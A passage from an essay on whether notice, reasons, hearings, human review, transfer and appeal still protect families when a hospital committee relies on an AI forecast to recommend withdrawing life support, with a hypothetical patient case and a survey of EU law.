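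The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of power does not justify it if the power itself produced the acceptance. This suggests it is better to test whether people still accept a decision after learning how it was made than to measure their satisfaction. Suppose Ruth accepts the committee's decision after a kind and patient meeting. She then learns that the 2% forecast came from records in which doctors had stopped treating 90 of 100 similar patients, and that the committee had never disagreed with a doctor. If she would no longer accept the decision, her earlier acceptance was a poor sign of its legitimacy. Researchers could run this test with relatives of patients who recovered, since telling a bereaved daughter that the process was flawed could hurt her when it is too late to change anything.

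## Which procedural safeguards still work when an AI system recommends or decides?

Suppose Mr Doyle's hospital follows all seven steps of the five societies' statement, but its committee also uses an AI system. The hospital has set the system to recommend withdrawing treatment when a patient's chance of waking is below 5%. The system estimates Mr Doyle's chance at 2%, so it recommends withdrawal. Ruth still gets notice, a hearing and an appeal. But the societies designed these steps as a check on doctors, and some of the steps are less effective when the doctors rely on software.

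### Notice and reasons

Notice tells a family that a decision is coming and gives them time to prepare. If Ruth doesn't know about the AI system, she may prepare for the wrong argument. She could spend a week finding a neurologist to question the doctors' judgement when the committee is mainly relying on the system's forecast. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that American states using algorithms have often failed to give proper notice. Some people never learned that the state had made a decision about them, and others received no proper explanation or too little information about how to appeal.

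This is easy to fix. The notice could state the system's name and version, the outcome it predicts, its forecast for Mr Doyle and how the committee will use that forecast. The timing of the notice also matters. If a low score on day three led the doctors to hold back a new treatment, a notice in week three comes too late for Ruth to contest that decision.

Giving reasons lets a family see what a decision is based on and what might change it. The usual objection to AI here is that many systems are opaque, so nobody can trace how the facts about a patient produced the forecast. Prince and colleagues consider this a particular concern in futility disputes, because these often arise when doctors have not been open about what they expect or why they want to stop treatment. They reply that doctors can be opaque too, and that greater accuracy may make up for a missing explanation.

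That is a good reply about forecasts, because Ruth could reasonably trust an unexplained forecast if the system had been right about enough similar patients whose treatment continued. But it does not cover the recommendation to withdraw, because no record of past accuracy can show that a 2% chance is too small. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) distinguish explanations from justifications. An explanation describes how a system produced its output, for example by listing the test results that lowered Mr Doyle's score. A justification uses an outside standard to show that the output is appropriate. The people who chose the 5% threshold can try to justify it even if nobody understands the model, so the model's opacity does not excuse them from doing so.

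AI systems can be opaque because they are too complex to follow or because companies keep them secret, a distinction Gilad Abiri draws in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. A hospital can avoid the secrecy by buying only systems that independent reviewers may examine.

Prince and colleagues suggest that a doctor or another AI tool could supply reasons for an opaque system's output afterwards. This is risky because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not reliably stop people from over-trusting a system, and sometimes make them trust its mistakes more. A fluent paragraph about Mr Doyle's brain scan might persuade Ruth without describing what the system did. It would be safer to give her the forecast and its tested accuracy, the evidence about her father's wishes, and the threshold, including who chose it and why.

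### The hearing

At a hearing, Ruth can tell the committee things it doesn't know, such as that her father went to church every Sunday, and argue about how much they matter. The committee members can take this into account even if the AI system can't because it has no place to enter a patient's religion. But if they have already read the system's recommendation to withdraw treatment, they may treat her evidence as an obstacle to a decision they have half made.

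Alfrink and colleagues cite the argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless the person affected can have a real exchange with the people in control. To make such an exchange more likely, the committee could hear Ruth first and write down a provisional view before looking at the recommendation. Someone who understands the system should attend, with the power to correct an entry and rerun the forecast. If Ruth showed that the record overstates how long her father went without a heartbeat, everyone could see how much the correction changes the forecast.

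### Can a reviewer correct the system?

An independent doctor can catch mistakes that the treating team has stopped noticing. Many AI laws and guidelines rely on a similar safeguard, human oversight, in which a person checks the system's output. There is only weak evidence that people do this well.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to tell true statements from lies with a model's help. One model was right 90% of the time, but people using it were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. People using a much weaker model were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. The article cites a 2024 meta-analysis that similarly found that working together tends to help on tasks where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better.

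Doctors do not seem to be an exception. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Models have improved a lot since then, so a doctor who overrules one on a task like this is now probably more likely to be wrong.

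People also accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The researchers had first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop might be smaller with a real tool. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

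Junior doctors may be the hardest group to give a role in checking AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The doctors who gain most from a model's advice may therefore also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

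Studies of courts suggest that judges who are free to overrule a tool bring both knowledge and prejudice to the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found that people often overruled such tools. Some judges did better than the tool. In sentencing, however, the defendant's race, age and employment helped predict when a judge would depart from the tool's advice.

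A reviewer is useful only if the mistakes they catch outweigh the ones they introduce. Suppose a share *a* of the system's recommendations to stop are right. The reviewer overrules a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *w* of the right ones. Review then reduces the number of mistakes only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*.

If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one to do more good than harm. A reviewer who catches half the errors would do more harm than good by rejecting more than one in 18 of the correct recommendations.

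That treats all mistakes as equal. If wrongly stopping treatment is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the condition becomes

(1 − *a*) × *c* × *k* > *a* × *w*.

With *k* = 9 and the same system, this reduces to *c* > *w*, so the reviewer only has to be more likely to overrule a wrong recommendation than a right one. The studies above mostly count correct answers, but a mistaken withdrawal kills someone, so they are a poor guide to whether a reviewer should be able to block a withdrawal.

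Hospitals can also make reviewers better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several known methods:

- make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation;
- show a range instead of a single number;
- require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing;
- limit workloads so that reviewers have time to think;
- check a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

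The first of these matters most for Ruth, because a second opinion isn't fully independent if the doctor has already seen the system's score. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also raises the problem that reviewers get little practice at finding mistakes if a system makes few of them. A hospital could mix old cases in which the system was wrong into the reviewers' caseload and count how many they catch.

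### Time and transfer

While treatment continues, people can still correct a mistake, and the patient has a chance to show signs of recovery. Waiting therefore has uses beyond making a forecast, even though a system that produces a recommendation in seconds may make it seem pointless. Ruth, for example, needs the extra days to look for a letter, and her father may wake if given more time.

Frequent updates create a different risk, that a random dip in the forecast will end treatment. Suppose a patient's true chance of waking is above the threshold for continuing treatment, but random variation in the measurements pushes the forecast below it on one day in 20. If each day's variation is independent, the chance of at least one low forecast in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but a hospital that acts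 on the first low forecast will still stop some patients' treatment by accident. The hospital should instead fix the dates for reassessment in advance, as in a time-limited trial, and ignore dips in between. Treatment should also continue until a person has decided to stop it and any appeal is over, because if it stopped by default, a patient could die when a doctor missed a message.

A transfer lets a family look for a doctor who disagrees. Suppose ten other hospitals each have a 0.8 probability of refusing Mr Doyle. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so Ruth has an 89% chance of finding a place. Now suppose all ten follow the same model, which recommends refusal for 80% of patients like him. Either every hospital refuses or none does, so the chance that all refuse rises to 80% and Ruth's chance of finding a place falls to 20%, even though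 each hospital is as likely to refuse as before. If only seven hospitals follow the model and three decide independently, the chance that all refuse is still 0.8 × 0.8³, or about 41%.

A shared model also makes the refusals less informative. Ruth would have some reason to think again if ten hospitals had examined Mr Doyle's records separately and all said no, but she would learn almost nothing new from ten refusals based on the same forecast.

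Texas hospitals already tend to follow one another's refusals, and a shared model would make this worse. Families would also be less likely to find a doctor who disagrees, so disagreement among doctors would protect them less. One remedy is to send other hospitals the scans and records without the score, and ask their doctors for an opinion before they consult any system. If a hospital then refuses, it should state which model it used, so Ruth can tell how many separate judgements she has received.

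### An appeal that can change the outcome

Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles, one of which was contestability. The submitters disagreed on exactly what the word meant, but they treated it as a way to protect individuals, and mostly expected challenges to an algorithm's decision to work like challenges to a person's. Even simple appeals can fail in practice. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Many of those 230 had received no instructions on how to appeal, or never got an answer.

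Some computer scientists have proposed a narrower remedy called recourse, which gives people a list of changes that would get them a different result. A bank that refused a loan might tell the applicant to pay off a credit card. Recourse is no use to Mr Doyle, who can't become younger or undo his brain injury. It also assumes that the original decision was right, which is what Ruth disputes.

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, point out that explaining an output does not show whether the system followed the rules. They propose that organisations write the rules precisely enough to check, keep the data behind each decision, and preserve the version of the system that made it. If the hospital has since updated its model, running the new version would not show what happened in Mr Doyle's case. If a rule barred the system from recommending withdrawal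 within 72 hours of a cardiac arrest, an appeals body could check in minutes whether the system had followed it. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best for rules that are clear and depend little on the outside world. "Treatment must be in the patient's best interests" is not that kind of rule, so people would still have to hear that part of Ruth's appeal.

A family appealing against a decision to withdraw life support should be able to see at least as much of the evidence as a driver appealing against a parking fine in Amsterdam. When the city's camera cars find a vehicle parked without payment, a person checks the photographs before the city issues a fine. Alfrink and colleagues report that the driver can then see the photographs on a website and has six weeks to appeal.

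Abiri's main requirement is that a review must be able to change the outcome. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including information about the model. The organisation under review must not control which cases they hear, and if the reviewers miss a deadline, their silence should not count as a refusal. Without such powers, he warns, people learn that the process is only a performance.

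An appeals body that only runs the same model again fails this test, because the model will usually give the same answer from the same data. In Mr Doyle's case, the body would need the power to set the forecast aside and order the hospital to continue treatment. It should also be able to make the hospital reconsider a rule that keeps leading to successful appeals.

### One patient's case and the hospital's rule

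Most appeals are about whether an organisation handled one case properly. Suppose the appeals body finds that Mr Doyle's data were correct, that the model works well for patients like him, and that 2% is below the 5% threshold. Ruth would lose, even though her objection is to the threshold itself. The disabled people who challenged Idaho's budget formula faced the same difficulty. So somebody must also review the choices built into the system: which outcome it predicts, where the threshold lies, and how much worse it is to stop treatment wrongly than to continue it wrongly.

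Public reporting can show when those choices need review. Reports on hospital disputes record how often committees overrule families and what happens to the patients. An AI system could make such reports more complete, because it can log every recommendation, including those that never led to a dispute. But last year's figures may describe a model the hospital has since replaced.

An update can also change a rule without anyone announcing it. Suppose a new version lowers the forecast for one group of patients from 6% to 4%. The threshold is still 5%, but the system now recommends withdrawal for all of them. The new forecasts may be more accurate, and the change may be justified, but nobody outside the hospital would know about it.

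*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American federal agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, keep a dossier on each system that records its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new process, much as it would to change a written rule. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. A hospital could adopt the dossier and the rule about updates without any new law. It could also publish how often the system recommended stopping treatment, how often reviewers disagreed, and what happened to patients whose treatment continued despite that recommendation. If reviewers almost never disagreed, that could mean that the system was very good or that nobody was checking it, so outsiders would still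 need to examine a sample of cases.

Abiri argues that important rules for AI should come from bodies the public already recognises, such as legislatures, regulators or professional bodies with public duties. Such a body could set the threshold, advised by panels of representative citizens who have heard the evidence. The developer and the doctors seem less suited to setting it. The developer understands the model but has no authority over Ruth, and may sell the same setting to hundreds of hospitals. Her father's doctors know what the treatment does to him, but they need the bed and have no special knowledge of which odds are worth taking.

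Of these, a public body has the best claim to set the threshold, because people outside the hospital can question it and replace its members. It could still choose a threshold under which devout families lose nearly every time. One way to limit that harm, in keeping with dissensus, is to use the threshold only to help decide who gets a scarce bed. When beds are free, a forecast below the threshold would only lead to a review.

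### What European law gives a patient

If Mr Doyle were in a hospital in the European Union, Ruth might look to the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and to the EU's AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then, as Lyons and colleagues explain, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 would clearly matter if software ended Mr Doyle's treatment by itself. If the software outputs "withdraw" and a doctor agrees, the decision is probably not solely automated. The boundary has been less certain since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing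 a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Ruth could argue that a committee which nearly always follows its system relies on it in much the same way.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or overriding the output. This duty on developers does not give Ruth a personal right to have someone review her father's case. Under Article 86, however, people seriously affected by a decision have the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right covers decisions in which a human took part.

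Much of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Provision | What it gives a patient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from solely automated decisions, and a right to contest those that the law allows | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee and override | Applies from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
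| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has little effect until the high-risk categories it relies on take effect in December 2027 |

Even in 2028, Ruth may have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The article covers only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A tool that forecasts whether Mr Doyle will wake is more likely to count as a medical device. Medical devices must meet the high-risk rules by 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, but a separate part of the Act makes them high-risk, so Article 86 would not cover them. The woman with pneumonia might be entitled to an explanation of how AI affected her wait for a bed, even if Ruth is not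 entitled to one about her father's ventilator.

If a tool is already in use when the rules take effect, the rules generally apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Should a system ever decide alone?

Prince and colleagues want to leave the final decision to doctors or courts, and the case for doing so does not depend on doctors being more accurate. If someone decides that Ruth's father will die, she can reasonably want an answer from a person who understood the case and could have decided otherwise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for such control. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could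 influence it. A person can also respond to something nobody planned for, such as a letter that arrives on the morning treatment is due to be withdrawn.

Supporters of delegation can reply that the hospital's board would answer for the system, as it does for other hospital policies. They can add that a doctor who signs a hundred recommendations a week without time to read them could be blamed but could not properly explain the decision to Ruth. This is a good argument against token signatures. The reply about the board is less convincing, because the board could explain why it chose a 5% threshold but may know nothing about Mr Doyle.

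The best argument for letting a system decide is that it might be fairer than a committee. Committees can treat similar patients differently depending on who attends. Prince and colleagues note that doctors' judgements are prone to bias, and that an AI system may be less biased even if its training data are flawed. An AI system is also easier to test. An auditor could take Mr Doyle's file, change only his race or his insurance, and see whether the recommendation changes. Nobody can run that test on a committee, because its members would remember the first hearing. A family that expects doctors to side with other doctors might prefer a system that outsiders had tested this way.

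However, a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If one committee undervalues disabled patients, the harm is mostly limited to its hospital and a family may escape it through a transfer, but a transfer may not help if a widely used system makes the same mistake. Testing helps, but someone has to decide what counts as fair. Prince and colleagues cite a proof that when outcomes differ between groups, a system cannot in general give each group well-calibrated forecasts and also have equal rates of false alarms and missed cases across groups. Leaving race out of the data does not solve this, because other facts about a patient can stand in for race.

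The evidence for delegation is also incomplete, because the studies in which people made a system's answers worse used questions with a known answer, such as whether a statement was a lie or which disease a patient had. The question of whether a 2% chance of waking is worth pursuing has no such answer. A system that applies a 5% threshold to everyone treats patients alike, but its decision about Ruth could still be wrong if 5% is the wrong threshold.

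The two sides might agree to let a system extend treatment by a week without asking anyone, but let only a person end it. Extending treatment by mistake is usually easier to correct than stopping it by mistake, so there is less need for an answerable person to decide on extensions. But each automatic extension could keep the woman with pneumonia waiting. The hospital would therefore need to limit the number of extensions before a person reviewed the case, and count her wait as one of the rule's effects.
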